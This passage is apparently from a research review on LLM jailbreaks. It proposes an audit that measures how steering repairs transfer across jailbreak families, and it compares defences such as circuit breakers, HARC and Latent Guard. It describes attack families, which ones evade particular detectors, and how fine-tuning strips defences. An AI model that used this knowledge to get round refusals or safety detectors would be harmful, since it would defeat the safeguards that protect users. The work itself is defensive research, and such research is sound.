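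Researchers could test the role of architecture more cleanly with Mamba 2.8B and Pythia 2.8B, which are the same size, learned from the same text, and have had no safety training. They could give both models the same refusal training, attack them with the same families of jailbreaks, and compare the results with those from two copies of Pythia trained to refuse in different ways. If the two training methods produced a larger difference in which attacks succeeded than the two architectures did, the case for blaming the transformer architecture would be weak.

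## What an audit would need to show

One experiment could distinguish the three views. Researchers would learn a repair from each family of jailbreaks, apply it to every other family, and count how many jailbreaks it stops. If jailbreaks exploit one mechanism, a repair learned from personas should also stop ciphers. If they disrupt a few stages, it should stop only the families that disrupt the same stage as personas. If they exploit many mechanisms, it should stop little besides personas. Ball and colleagues ran similar steering tests, but a decisive audit needs a wider choice of attacks, narrower repairs and more controls.

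### Choosing families and requests

An audit would need to cover varied families of attack, because the choice of families can decide the result in advance. An audit of six kinds of role-play would probably find one weakness and reveal nothing about ciphers. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell et al., 2026) reports that persona jailbreaks transfer between models far more often than cipher-based ones. It suggests that natural-language attacks exploit representations that many models share, while ciphers rely on quirks of particular models. If so, ciphers are the family most likely to need a separate repair, and leaving them out would bias the audit towards finding a single weakness. The audit should also include multi-turn attacks, which spread their influence over a conversation and may work differently from any single-prompt attack.

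An audit could reasonably cover eight families of jailbreak: personas, fictional framing, persuasion, optimised suffixes, iterative rewriting, ciphers, code obfuscation and multi-turn escalation. The attacks within each family should be recent. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which automatically rebuilds published attacks and runs them under the same test on ten models, warns that small or outdated collections miss newer mechanisms and hide how poorly attacks transfer.

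The researchers should then keep only requests that the model refuses when asked plainly, as Ball and colleagues did for their steering tests. If the model answers the plain request, the jailbreak has no effect for a repair to undo. A model that samples its answers may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, so the researchers should ask several times and keep only the requests it always refuses. They should also rerun each successful jailbreak without the repair. Some will fail the second time by chance, and the audit would otherwise credit those failures to the repair.

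Finally, they should estimate repairs on one set of requests and test them on a separate set. Otherwise a repair could look effective on its own family because it had been fitted to those particular requests.

### Estimating a repair from one family

A jailbreak changes a model's activations in ways that have nothing to do with harm. A cipher, for instance, makes any request look like a cipher, harmless ones included. A good repair should leave that change alone and restore only the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Chowdhury and colleagues' repair for role-play did this, and the same recipe works for any family:

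$$R_j = \left(\mu_{\text{harmful}}^{\text{plain}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}^{\text{plain}}\right) - \left(\mu_{\text{harmful}}^{\,j} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}^{\,j}\right)$$

Each $\mu$ is an average activation at a chosen layer and token, and the superscript $j$ marks averages over requests put into family $j$'s form. In the toy model, the harmful average minus the harmless average is (3, 1) for plain requests. Suppose a cipher moves these averages to (2, 3) and (1, 3), which shrinks the difference to (1, 0). The repair is then (3, 1) − (1, 0) = (2, 1).

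The strength of the repair also matters. The harmful cipher request scores 9 on the harmfulness direction and the harmless one scores 6, and the model refuses above 12. Adding the full repair raises the scores to 16 and 13, so the model refuses both. Adding half raises them to 12.5 and 9.5, so the model refuses only the harmful one. The researchers should fix the strength for each family on the estimation set, using both harmful and harmless requests.

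The audit should also include a repair other than steering, such as further safety training on one jailbreak family at a time, and check whether both repairs show the same pattern of transfer.

An audit would need to run the tests rather than only compare the repair vectors by similarity, because vectors that look almost unrelated can still share a direction that helps with many kinds of mistake. Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) found this in computer code. For *Many Repairs, One Direction*, they built 48,000 pairs of programs that use cryptography, each pair differing in one security decision, such as the length of a key or the source of random numbers. They subtracted the model's activations on the insecure program from those on the secure one to get a repair vector. Vectors for different mistakes in the same programming language had an average similarity of about 0.1, compared with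 0.6 to 0.7 for the same mistake in different languages. Yet one shared direction per model raised the share of secure programs by 5 to 15 percentage points, and it also helped with kinds of mistake that the researchers had left out when they built it.

A gain of that size shows that nearly perpendicular repairs can have a common effect, but not that the mistakes have one cause. Lu and colleagues also found that the longest average repair vectors were 14 to 23 times the length of the shortest. An audit that adds vectors at their natural length would compare strong pushes with weak ones, so it should also report results at equal lengths.

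### The transfer table

The results fit in a table with one row for each repair and one column for each family of attacks. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$T_{ij} = \frac{\text{successes of family } j \text{ that repair } i \text{ turns into refusals}}{\text{successes of family } j}$$

Consider an invented example with four families: personas, multi-turn attacks, ciphers and code obfuscation. In every version of it, each repair reverses 90% of its own family's successes. If all jailbreaks exploit one weakness, suppose each repair also reverses 85% of the successes of every other family. If each family exploits its own weakness, suppose it reverses only 10%. If there are two weaknesses, one behind the first two families and one behind the last two, suppose it reverses 85% within the group and 15% outside it. The table for the two-group case would be:

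| Repair learned from | Personas | Multi-turn | Ciphers | Code obfuscation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personas | 90% | 85% | 15% | 15% |
| Multi-turn | 85% | 90% | 15% | 15% |
| Ciphers | 15% | 15% | 90% | 85% |
| Code obfuscation | 15% | 15% | 85% | 90% |

The groups are easy to see here because related families are next to each other and the numbers are clean. They might not be in a real table, with eight families in arbitrary order and noise in every cell. The obvious summary, the average transfer to other families, hides them. In this table each repair reverses 85%, 15% and 15% of the other three families' successes, an average of 38%. The average would be the same if every repair reversed 38% of every other family's successes, but then there would be no groups.

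### Counting weaknesses with the participation ratio

The participation ratio is a better summary because it estimates how many independent patterns a table contains. Its ingredients are the table's eigenvalues, which measure the strength of the separate patterns that add up to the table. If all the rows are alike, one eigenvalue is large and the rest are zero. If the rows have nothing in common, the eigenvalues are about equal. With eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ the ratio is

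$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe the participation ratio as a soft count of nonzero eigenvalues. If three eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly 3, and a tiny fourth eigenvalue barely changes it. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) uses the ratio to compare people's answers to 15 survey questions with the answers language models give in their place. A ratio near 15 would mean that answers to the questions vary independently, and a ratio near 1 would mean that they all vary together.

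For a symmetric table, calculating the ratio doesn't require finding the eigenvalues, because their sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries, and the sum of their squares equals the sum of the squares of all the entries. In the two-group example, the diagonal entries add up to 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, and 3.6² = 12.96. The squares of all the entries add up to 4 × 0.81 + 4 × 0.7225 + 8 × 0.0225 = 6.31. The ratio is 12.96 / 6.31, or about 2.1. The next table gives the same calculation for the other invented cases and two new ones.

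| Invented result | Average transfer to other families | Eigenvalues | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism | 85% | 3.45, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.1 |
| Many mechanisms | 10% | 1.20, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 3.9 |
| Two groups of two | 38% | 2.05, 1.45, 0.05, 0.05 | 2.1 |
| No groups, 38% everywhere | 38% | 2.05, 0.52, 0.52, 0.52 | 2.6 |
| A group of three and one separate family | 50% | 2.64, 0.86, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.7 |

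The ratio gives the right count for the first three cases but is less informative for the last two. Weak transfer everywhere gives 2.6, not far from the value for two clean groups, and the eigenvalues distinguish those two cases much better. Two groups of unequal size give 1.7, because the ratio counts a small group as less than a whole one. HARC's results suggested a split of this kind, with code obfuscation separate from three other attacks. The audit should therefore publish the whole table and its eigenvalues along with the ratio.

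Testing more families would help, because the ratio for a table like these can't exceed the number of families. An audit of four families could therefore never show five weaknesses. With eight families and the same percentages, the one-mechanism, two-group and many-mechanisms cases give ratios of 1.1, 2.1 and 7.4.

Real tables are not symmetric, since a repair learned from personas may work on encyclopedia requests when the reverse repair does not. Averaging the table with its mirror image makes the calculation possible but hides these one-way effects. Researchers often also subtract the average from their data before computing the ratio, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) does when it measures how varied language models' answers are. That paper notes that centred data show the shape of the spread but not the shared direction. Here the shared part is what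 the one-mechanism view predicts, so subtracting each column's average from the one-mechanism table would raise its ratio from 1.1 to 3.

A low ratio can also occur without a shared weakness. If every repair made the model refuse everything, all the entries would be 100% and the ratio would be exactly 1. Ball and colleagues' full table for Vicuna 13B gives a ratio of about 1.05, but a shared weakness and a strong push towards refusal would both produce that number, and only the controls can distinguish the two.

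### What each control rules out

A random vector of the same length rules out the possibility that any disturbance would have stopped the attack. The size of the effect varies greatly between families. On Vicuna 13B, Ball and colleagues' random vector stopped none of the jailbreaks that forbid refusal phrases but 75% of those that ask for an encyclopedia article with a title. The same raw score therefore means different things in different columns. If a random vector reverses a share $c_j$ of family $j$'s successes, the corrected entry is

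$$T'_{ij} = \frac{T_{ij} - c_j}{1 - c_j}$$

A repair that reversed 80% of the encyclopedia jailbreaks would score (0.80 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.2, while one that reversed 80% of the jailbreaks that forbid refusal phrases would still score 0.8. A vector from an attack that usually fails, such as translation into Italian, is a stricter control because it reflects a change in the prompt's form that doesn't break refusal.

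An audit would need to check that each repair doesn't just make the model refuse more often. It could do this with harmless requests in the same form as the jailbreak, such as a recipe in the same cipher or a travel question to the same persona. Two attacks count as exploiting one weakness only if the shared repair leaves harmless requests alone. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) tests a defence that puts one example of a harmful request and its refusal before the user's prompt, with the example chosen to suit each model. On 100 harmless prompts, the defence cut the rate at which the models complied from 73% to 41% by one measure and from 68% to 47% by another. On attacks not used to choose the example, harmful answers fell by about as much as refusals of harmless prompts rose. A table of repairs like this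 would show excellent transfer between attacks but give almost no evidence about whether the attacks share a cause.

The researchers should fill one table for each of several depths, to distinguish a shared cause from a shared final step. If attacks start from different weaknesses and converge just before the answer, repairs will transfer poorly to other families at the earliest depth where they work on their own, and well at later depths. If the attacks share a weakness from the start, repairs should transfer well at every depth where they work at all. Results from the last layers need care, because a lower success rate may only mean that the repair has damaged the model's output. When Ball and colleagues steered Qwen1.5 14B at layer 40, the success rate fell from 77% with a random vector to between 25% and 43% with jailbreak vectors, but many of the answers were one token repeated over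 and over.

The judge has to read whole answers and sort them into refusals, harmful answers and broken output, and only refusals should count as reversals. An automatic judge can also mistake a harmless answer for a successful attack. In Ball and colleagues' first measurements, an attack that imposes a data format scored 100% on Llama 3 8B, but the model had only repeated the harmful question, so they excluded the attack. Kirch and colleagues used a judge that rejects vague or incoherent answers but still counts harmful answers that come with a warning, which is a sensible rule for an audit.

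The number of successes per family limits what the table can show. With 20 successes, as in most of Ball and colleagues' tests, a repair that reverses 17 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 95%, and one that reverses three has an interval of about 5% to 36%. Twenty successes are therefore enough to tell these extremes apart but too few to measure a partial effect, since a repair that reverses eight could have a true rate anywhere from 22% to 61%. With 100 successes and 40 reversals, the interval narrows to 31% to 50%. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of jailbreaks hidden in images, set a better standard by running 313 trials for each combination of five attacks and five models and giving an interval for every result.

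This takes more requests on well-defended models. In Kirch and colleagues' data, the median attack succeeded on 2% of requests to Llama 3.2 3B and 26% of requests to Ministral 8B. At 2%, collecting 100 successes takes about 5,000 requests, but their collection had 300. Researchers who cannot run that many should leave the family out of the table instead of filling its column with guesses from a few cases.

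An audit should hold out some families until the analysis is finished. Researchers have to choose layers, tokens and strengths, and any choice that uses all the families can make transfer look better than it is. Kirch and colleagues left out one attack at a time when they trained their probes. Even so, information from held-out data can easily influence the analysis by accident. Lu and colleagues tested how well their shared direction matched repairs in programs they had set aside, but they had already chosen the layer using all the programs. An audit could set aside two of the eight families at the start, fix every setting using the other six, and only then test on the last two.

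The last control is to attack the repaired model. The sealed families test a repair on existing prompts that weren't used to develop it, but an attacker would write new ones to get around it. The researchers should rerun the attacks that search for a working prompt, such as optimised suffixes and iterative rewriting, with the repair switched on, and give the search the same number of attempts against a model with a random vector added. If the search soon finds new successes in a family that the repair had apparently fixed, the repair blocked a set of prompts without fixing the weakness behind them. The researchers can then add the new successes to the table as a separate family.

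### Repeating the audit on new models

A result from one model may hold only for that model, so the researchers should settle the whole procedure on the first model and then run it unchanged on others, estimating new repairs for each.

Helm and colleagues' work suggests how to choose the other models. They compared 82 models from 24 providers by their answers to the same prompts, then moved defences from one model to another. Defences worked less well when the models behaved less alike. Choosing a source model that behaved similarly worked better than choosing one from the same provider, and three well-chosen models gave 93% to 99% of the benefit available from 23. These defences were text in the prompt rather than changes to activations, and they were moved between models rather than between families of attack. Still, three models that behave very differently are probably a better test than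 ten that behave alike. The audit should include at least one model that resists most attacks, since the strongest evidence for transfer comes from models that were easy to jailbreak.

### Results to commit to in advance

Before the audit, the researchers should write down which results would count against each view. Otherwise, they could interpret almost any table of results to fit the view they favour. If the jailbreaks fell into two groups, for example, they might describe the result as "one mechanism with exceptions" or "many mechanisms with some overlap".

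| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism | Repairs work about as well on other families as on their own, at every depth where they work at all, with a ratio near 1 | A family that its own repair fixes and the others' repairs mostly miss, on most models |
| Few stages | Families fall into a few groups that share repairs, and the groups match the stages that the researchers assigned beforehand | No groups, or groups that change from model to model or cut across the assigned stages |
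| Many mechanisms | Repairs rarely work outside their own family, with a ratio near the number of families | Strong transfer, beyond the controls, between families with nothing in common on the surface |

The few-stages view is more specific than "there are two or three weaknesses", so it needs the extra condition about stages. Before filling the table, the researchers should measure the harm signal and the refusal signal for each family and assign the family to a stage. Persona framing usually keeps the harm signal and loses the refusal signal, while code obfuscation loses both, so under this view the two would not share an early repair. If the table showed two clean groups, one containing both a persona and a cipher, there would be few weaknesses, but stages of processing would not explain them.

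The cut-offs are a matter of judgement. One reasonable rule is that a repair transfers if its corrected score on another family is at least half that family's score with its own repair. In the invented example, 85% against 90% passes easily and 15% against 90% fails. The rule should apply only to families whose own repair works, because otherwise the results reflect the repair method more than the attack. If most repairs were weak on their own families, the audit would have failed and would support none of the three views.

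Some results would still be ambiguous. If 40% of each repair's effect transferred to every other attack, each attack might exploit both a shared weakness and one of its own, or the repairs might be imprecise. Testing a second kind of repair would help distinguish these explanations, because steering and further training should be imprecise in different ways.

### Two partial audits

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (February 2026) partly addresses this. For each layer of eight models, the study stacked the activations of many prompts into a three-way array, indexed by prompt, token position and activation entry, and used tensor decomposition to split it into 20 simple patterns. From the early layers onwards, a classifier could reliably tell jailbreaks from ordinary prompts using the strength of each pattern in a prompt.

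The classifier was used to defend a version of Llama 3.1 8B. As the model processed a prompt, the defence skipped every layer where the classifier's estimated chance of a jailbreak was above 70%. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks from getting a harmful answer, and 94 of 100 harmless prompts still got a normal one. Skipping only the attention step stopped 61 jailbreaks and kept 92 normal answers.

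This study cannot separate the three views, for several reasons. The researchers used one defence for all the attacks and did not learn a repair from one family and test it on another, so there is no transfer table. The prompts were mostly personas, role-play and instructions to ignore safety rules, with no optimised suffixes or iterative rewriting. The training and test jailbreaks originally came from the same public collection. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked against the defence were persona or role-play prompts, so it did not fully cover even the kind of attack it had learned from.

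The choice of model is also a problem. The researchers used a version whose refusals someone had already removed, so that its own safeguards would not obscure the effect of their defence. But such a model has little refusal left for a jailbreak to break or a repair to restore. They also counted truncated, repetitive and incoherent answers to jailbreaks as successful defences, and the published total of 78 does not separate these from sensible answers. Nor did they compare the defence with skipping the same number of layers at random. The 94 normal answers are no substitute for that comparison, because the defence skips only the layers that the classifier flags, and the classifier may have flagged few of them on harmless prompts.

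The classifier also separated the two kinds of prompt in base models, which have not been trained to refuse. In those models it cannot be detecting the failure of a safeguard, and it may be detecting only the style of jailbreak prompts. The researchers caution that a layer where the prompts separate well does not necessarily cause the jailbreak.

The other partial audit is a preregistration, whose author posted the design and predictions on an online forum before running any tests. The author proposes a version of the one-mechanism view, in which safe behaviour requires a model to represent several things at once, such as the user's aim, possible harms and other readings of the request. On this view, jailbreaks narrow what the model represents. A persona fixes it on one identity, and a gradual conversation fixes it on its own recent answers. If so, anything that broadens the model's attention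 again should restore refusal, even if it has nothing to do with safety.

The plan was to jailbreak five models, insert unrelated material, and repeat the harmful prompt. Some of the material was meant to be broadening, such as a request for five cultural perspectives on a topic or an explanation of octopus intelligence. The controls were arithmetic problems and simple factual questions. The author gave about a 40% chance that the broadening material would restore refusal significantly more often than the controls, perhaps 25% that the controls would work equally well, and around 15% that nothing would work. The author also predicted that several perspectives would work better than a single subject, that the effect would appear in at least three of the five models, and that arithmetic would do little.

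This design is better than many published ones because it states the odds in advance and includes a control that could refute the hypothesis. If arithmetic had an effect, that would mean any interruption breaks a jailbreak. The post contains no results, though the author promised to publish them whatever the outcome.

Even a positive result would leave most of the question open. The repair is the same for every attack, so the test could show that many jailbreaks are fragile but not that they share a weakness. The author did not specify encoded attacks, the number of trials, or how to score the answers, and the design includes no harmless requests, which would show whether the extra material makes the models refuse more in general. Most importantly, the author planned to reach the models through an online service that returns answers but not activations, so the experiment can't check whether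 jailbreaks narrow anything inside them.

A researcher with access to the activations could check, using the participation ratio of the activations over the tokens of a prompt. The obvious way of doing so would give a misleading answer, however. Chun and colleagues showed that the usual estimate depends heavily on how much data goes into it. Under simplifying assumptions,

$$\frac{1}{PR_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{PR_{\text{true}}}$$

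where $P$ is the number of inputs and $Q$ the number of entries in each activation. Treat each token as an input, and suppose the true value is 50 and each activation has 4,000 entries. A plain request of 20 tokens would then measure about 14, and a jailbreak of 200 tokens about 40. The jailbreak would seem to broaden what the model represents, only because it is longer. Chun and colleagues offer a corrected estimate that largely removes this bias, though it assumes independent samples, which the tokens of one prompt are not. Comparing each jailbreak with a harmless prompt of the same length and form would be a simpler safeguard.

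## What each view implies for defences

Developers have to protect their models before anyone knows how many weaknesses jailbreaks exploit, and the right defence depends on the answer. If every jailbreak exploits the same weakness, developers should find and repair it. If jailbreaks disrupt a few stages of the model's processing, each stage needs its own safeguard, such as one that recognises disguised harm and another that makes the model refuse whatever it recognises. If each kind of attack exploits a different weakness, repairing one won't stop the others, so developers should train against as many attacks as possible and keep adding new ones.

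Researchers have built defences of each sort. The results are only a rough test of the advice, because a defence aimed at the right place can still fail if it is poorly tuned.

### One repair at the harmful answer

Attack prompts vary endlessly, but every successful one ends with the model writing a harmful answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed a defence that disrupts the activations behind harmful answers. They argued that these activations don't depend on the attack that elicited the answer, so the defence can be built without knowledge of attacks.

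Their method, circuit breakers, trains the model on two kinds of text. On harmful answers it penalises any similarity between the model's new activations and its original ones, and on ordinary conversations it penalises any change:

$$\mathcal{L} = c_1 \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{new}}, h_{\text{old}})\big)_{\text{harmful}} + c_2\, \lVert h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}} \rVert_{\text{ordinary}}$$

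The weights $c_1$ and $c_2$ shift the emphasis from the first half to the second as training goes on. In the toy model, an activation at (5, 2) during a harmful answer might move to (−2, 5), at right angles to the original. The first penalty is then zero and no longer changes the activation. The later layers can't use this activation to continue the answer, so the model breaks off or writes nonsense.

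A model that refuses well rarely produces harmful answers to train on. Zou and colleagues solved this problem by deleting the harmful requests from their training examples and keeping the answers, so the model processed harmful text without a request to refuse.

On Llama 3 8B, average compliance across plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack not used in the training fell from 38% to 4%, and scores on general ability tests barely changed. On Mistral 7B, it fell from 77% to 10%, although iterative rewriting still succeeded 23% of the time. The one-mechanism view predicts this kind of transfer, but such transfer would also occur if the attacks had different causes, since the repair acts after all of them have taken effect.

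Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, extended the idea with a loss of four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v_s \rVert - \alpha \lVert v_u \rVert - \beta \cos(A_u) + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}$$

Here $v_s$ is the change in activations on safe text and $v_u$ the change on unsafe text. Training keeps $v_s$ small and makes $v_u$ large. The third term makes activations on unsafe prompts more alike, which steers the model towards one consistent refusal. The last term keeps the model's answers to safe prompts close to the original model's. Yousefpour and colleagues reported that the method cut attack success by up to 95%, with negligible loss of usability.

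The second term of the representation bending loss keeps falling as activations move further from the originals, whereas circuit breakers stop pushing at a right angle. Representation bending's results probably depend heavily on the weight $\alpha$ and on when training ends, which may explain why another group got very different results with it.

### Making harm and refusal rise together

HARC comes from Chua and colleagues, whose earlier map of attacks showed that persona prompts remove a model's refusal signal but leave its harm signal. The obvious remedy is to train the model so that the two signals appear together.

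The method measures how strongly a prompt activates each direction by cosine similarity. Call the reading on the harmfulness direction at the end of the request $p_{\text{harm}}$, and the reading on the refusal direction just before the answer $p_{\text{ref}}$. The penalties for a harmful and a harmless prompt are

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

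$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\ p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ p_{\text{ref}})$$

where the margin $m$ is 0.5. Each term is a hinge: it is zero once the reading is where it should be and grows in a straight line otherwise. A harmful prompt with readings of 0.6 and 0.1 has a penalty of 0 + 0.4, and all of it pushes the refusal signal up. A harmless prompt with readings of −0.1 and 0.2 has a penalty of 0.2, which pushes its refusal signal down.

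The same penalties also apply to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the answer, to cover prompts that produce no harm signal until the model starts writing. These penalties use the two directions that Chua and colleagues built for answers. Another loss term trains the model on the text of refusals, and a third, with ten times the weight of the refusal term, keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. Training applies the coupling to at most four layers at a time, where harm and refusal are most distinct, and re-estimates the directions every 200 steps.

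Each hinge depends on only one reading, so the formulas link the two signals only indirectly, as Chua and colleagues acknowledge. Training still seems to couple them. Afterwards, the harm and refusal directions pointed more nearly the same way in the trained layers and later layers, and persona and rewritten prompts moved into the region of plain harmful requests.

#### What the scores measure

Chua and colleagues call their results attack success rates, and their main text describes a success as an answer that the judge, GPT-4o, labels as complying. Their appendix gives a different definition. The judge scored each answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the published figure is the rescaled average:

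$$\text{attack score} = \frac{\text{mean} - 1}{4}$$

An answer that offers only a warning or general information scores 2. If every answer scored 2, the attack score would be 25%, though none of the answers would help an attacker much. A score of 29% could come from 29 fully harmful answers and 71 refusals, or from 84 answers that score 2 and 16 that score 3, none of them fully harmful. This applies to every attack figure in the study, so the differences between defences are more informative than the scores themselves.

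#### The comparison with other defences

The table gives, as percentages, average scores over four attacks (iterative rewriting, persuasion, nested fiction and code obfuscation), the score for code obfuscation alone, and the share of harmless XSTest questions refused. Preference training rewards the safer answer in each pair shown to the model. Conditional steering doesn't change the model's weights, and adds a refusal vector only for prompts that meet a condition.

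| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B: average | Llama: code | Llama: harmless refused | Qwen2.5 7B: average | Qwen: code | Qwen: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 35.0 | 10.9 | 63.2 | 41.7 | 9.1 |
| Plain refusal training | 15.7 | 45.5 | 23.9 | 25.7 | 50.5 | 33.9 |
| Preference training | 6.7 | 15.7 | 48.8 | 32.4 | 39.7 | 16.5 |
| Circuit breakers | 12.0 | 27.7 | 11.3 | 50.9 | 39.2 | 5.7 |
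| Representation bending | 7.8 | 29.5 | 87.8 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 100.0 |
| Conditional steering | 35.5 | 34.3 | 28.3 | 58.9 | 40.2 | 12.6 |
| HARC | 9.2 | 29.0 | 3.5 | 13.3 | 34.0 | 2.6 |
| HARC, then preference training | 1.5 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 | 5.7 |

HARC is the only defence here that brought the average below 15% on both models without making them refuse more harmless questions. Circuit breakers came close on Llama but did little on Qwen, even after Chua and colleagues trained for more than three times as many steps. Preference training gave Llama a lower average than HARC but made it refuse nearly half of the harmless questions.

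The Qwen model trained with representation bending refused every harmless question and satisfied the instructions in only 0.4% of an instruction-following test. Chua and colleagues wrote their own version from the published algorithm because the released training script did not work with their software. These results may therefore reflect their settings more than the method, especially since it includes a term that rewards unlimited distance between representations.

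The last row complicates the advice to build one safeguard per stage, because safeguards for different weaknesses don't simply add up when developers install them by changing the same weights. On Llama, adding preference training to HARC nearly eliminated all four attacks, including code obfuscation. On Qwen, it cut code obfuscation from 34% to 19% but undid much of HARC's protection against the other three attacks. Rewriting rose from 14% to 35%, persuasion from 4% to 27% and nested fiction from 1% to 23%.

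The coupling also accounts for only part of HARC's effect. On the three attacks that Chua and colleagues used to compare versions, refusal training plus the term that preserves ordinary answers lowered Llama's average from 49% to 23%, and adding the coupling lowered it to 12%. The coupling therefore supplied about 30% of the improvement on Llama and, by the same calculation, about half on Qwen. Ordinary refusal training tends to increase refusals of harmless questions, but the coupling roughly halved them on Llama and cut them by almost three quarters on Qwen.

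That advantage shrank in larger models. In Qwen2.5 72B, HARC lowered the average attack score from 52% to 15%, but refusals on a second set of harmless requests rose from 3% to 15%.

#### Why code obfuscation survives

HARC lowered the code obfuscation score on Llama only from 35% to 29%. Chua and colleagues argue that the drop was small because the loss pushes each signal in proportion to its existing strength, and requests disguised as code produce almost no signal of either kind.

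The weak signals fit the measurements, but the proportional push doesn't follow from the formula. For an activation $h$ at angle $\theta$ to a direction, the cosine reading changes fastest at a rate of

$$\lVert \nabla_h\, p \rVert = \frac{\sin\theta}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

which is largest when the two are at right angles. A harmful prompt with a reading of zero also has the full penalty of 0.5 per term. If the training data had contained requests disguised as code, the loss would have pushed hard on them.

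Chua and colleagues trained on a public set of harmful requests that excluded the prompts from all four attack tests. This training could strengthen the internal features that plain harmful requests activate. Persona and rewritten prompts may share enough of these features for the training to help against them too, but requests disguised as code apparently don't.

If the loss can't act on such prompts, developers need another method to defend against code obfuscation, but if the data were the problem, HARC with some disguised requests added might be enough. Chua and colleagues suggest a similar fix, including disguised requests when estimating the directions, but leave it to future work.

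Llama partly detects the harm in code obfuscation attacks while writing its answer, so the half of HARC that works on the answer should have helped most against them. It did on Llama, where a version with only that half cut the attacks' success rate to 22%. On Qwen, the version with only the prompt half did better, with a success rate of 27% against 33% for the answer half.

### Reading the harm signal directly

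If a model often recognises harm but fails to refuse, a developer can use that recognition to detect harmful requests without changing how the model refuses. Zhao and colleagues do this with Latent Guard. It uses 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to compute their harm score for each request, averages the score over all layers, and flags the request if the average is positive. It needs no second model because the score comes from activations the model already computes.

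They compared it with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained specifically to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. The jailbreaks in the table had already succeeded against the model named in the first column. The last column covers harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, which a correct detector should pass.

| Model | Detector | Suffixes caught | Persuasion caught | Templates caught | Harmless requests passed |
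|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 0% | 76% | 84.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | Latent Guard | 100% | 41.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2% | 6.8% | 50% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent Guard | 91% | 65% | 100% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8% | 17.8% | 91.4% | 50% |
| Qwen2 7B | Latent Guard | 100% | 75% | 53.5% | 91.6% |

On Qwen2, Latent Guard caught 75% of the persuasion jailbreaks and 53.5% of the template jailbreaks, while Llama Guard caught 17.8% and 91.4%. A developer might want to run both and flag any request that either one flags. Based on these figures alone, the combination would catch between 75% and 93% of the persuasion jailbreaks and at least 91% of the template jailbreaks. It would also flag at least half of the harmless requests that Qwen2 had wrongly refused, because Llama Guard flags half of those by itself.

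Latent Guard did much worse on material unlike its 200 examples. On a collection of harmful messages that OpenAI published for testing moderation, the Qwen2 version caught 22% of the sexual content and 40% of the hate speech, while Llama Guard caught 92% and 75%. Adding as few as 50 examples from the same domain raised Latent Guard's rates to 94% and 92%. Zhao and colleagues reported results only for harmful categories in this test, so the extra examples may also have made the detector flag more harmless messages. On another collection, the Llama 2 version let through only 35% of the safe messages.

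The harm signal survived the training that made Zhao and colleagues' models comply with harmful requests, but HARC is easier to remove. When Chua and colleagues trained their HARC-protected Llama on harmful answers, its defence was gone after about 160 examples, about as quickly as the defence from plain refusal training. Circuit breakers resisted up to about 400. They think HARC is easy to undo because it changes only a small part of what the model computes, which is also why it does little collateral damage. This weakness threatens models whose weights are public, but anyone who can retrain a model can also switch off a detector attached to it.

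On the few-stages view, Latent Guard covers attacks that work after the model has recognised a request as harmful, but should miss attacks that prevent this recognition. The persuasion results support this, since persuasion often lowers the harm signal and was the hardest family for Latent Guard on two of the three models. By the same reasoning, Latent Guard should do badly on code obfuscation, which Zhao and colleagues did not test.

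The miss rates of two safeguards can be multiplied only if their misses are unrelated. For example, if a detector misses 25% of an attack's prompts and a repaired refusal misses 20%, only 5% get through both when the misses are unrelated. But if both safeguards depend on the harm signal and the attack suppresses it, the same prompts may get past both, and as many as 20% get through. Stacking Latent Guard on HARC would probably add least against code obfuscation, where both have the same weakness.

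### Learning from personas, defending against persuasion

CC-Delta, the defence in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, comes close to directly testing the one-mechanism view's advice. The researchers estimated it on four persona attacks and one request for an encyclopedia article, then tested it on seven other attacks: five kinds of persuasion, one that breaks sensitive words into fragments, and one that asks the model to continue a data file.

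The method runs a harmful request through the model twice, once alone and once inside a jailbreak, and compares sparse-autoencoder features on the tokens that both versions share. Across about 2,000 pairs, a statistical test picks out the features that shift in a consistent direction. While the model is in use, the defence adds the average shift back to the selected features:

$$z' = z + \alpha\,(m \odot \Delta)$$

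Here $\Delta$ is the average difference between the plain request and the jailbroken one, $m$ is a list of ones and zeros that selects features, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose a selected feature averages 8 on plain harmful requests and 3 inside jailbreaks. With $\alpha$ = 1, the defence adds 5 and restores it to 8. It also adds 5 to that feature in harmless requests, because the shift is the same for every prompt. The researchers show that the operation amounts to adding one fixed vector to the activation, so it is ordinary steering with a more carefully chosen vector.

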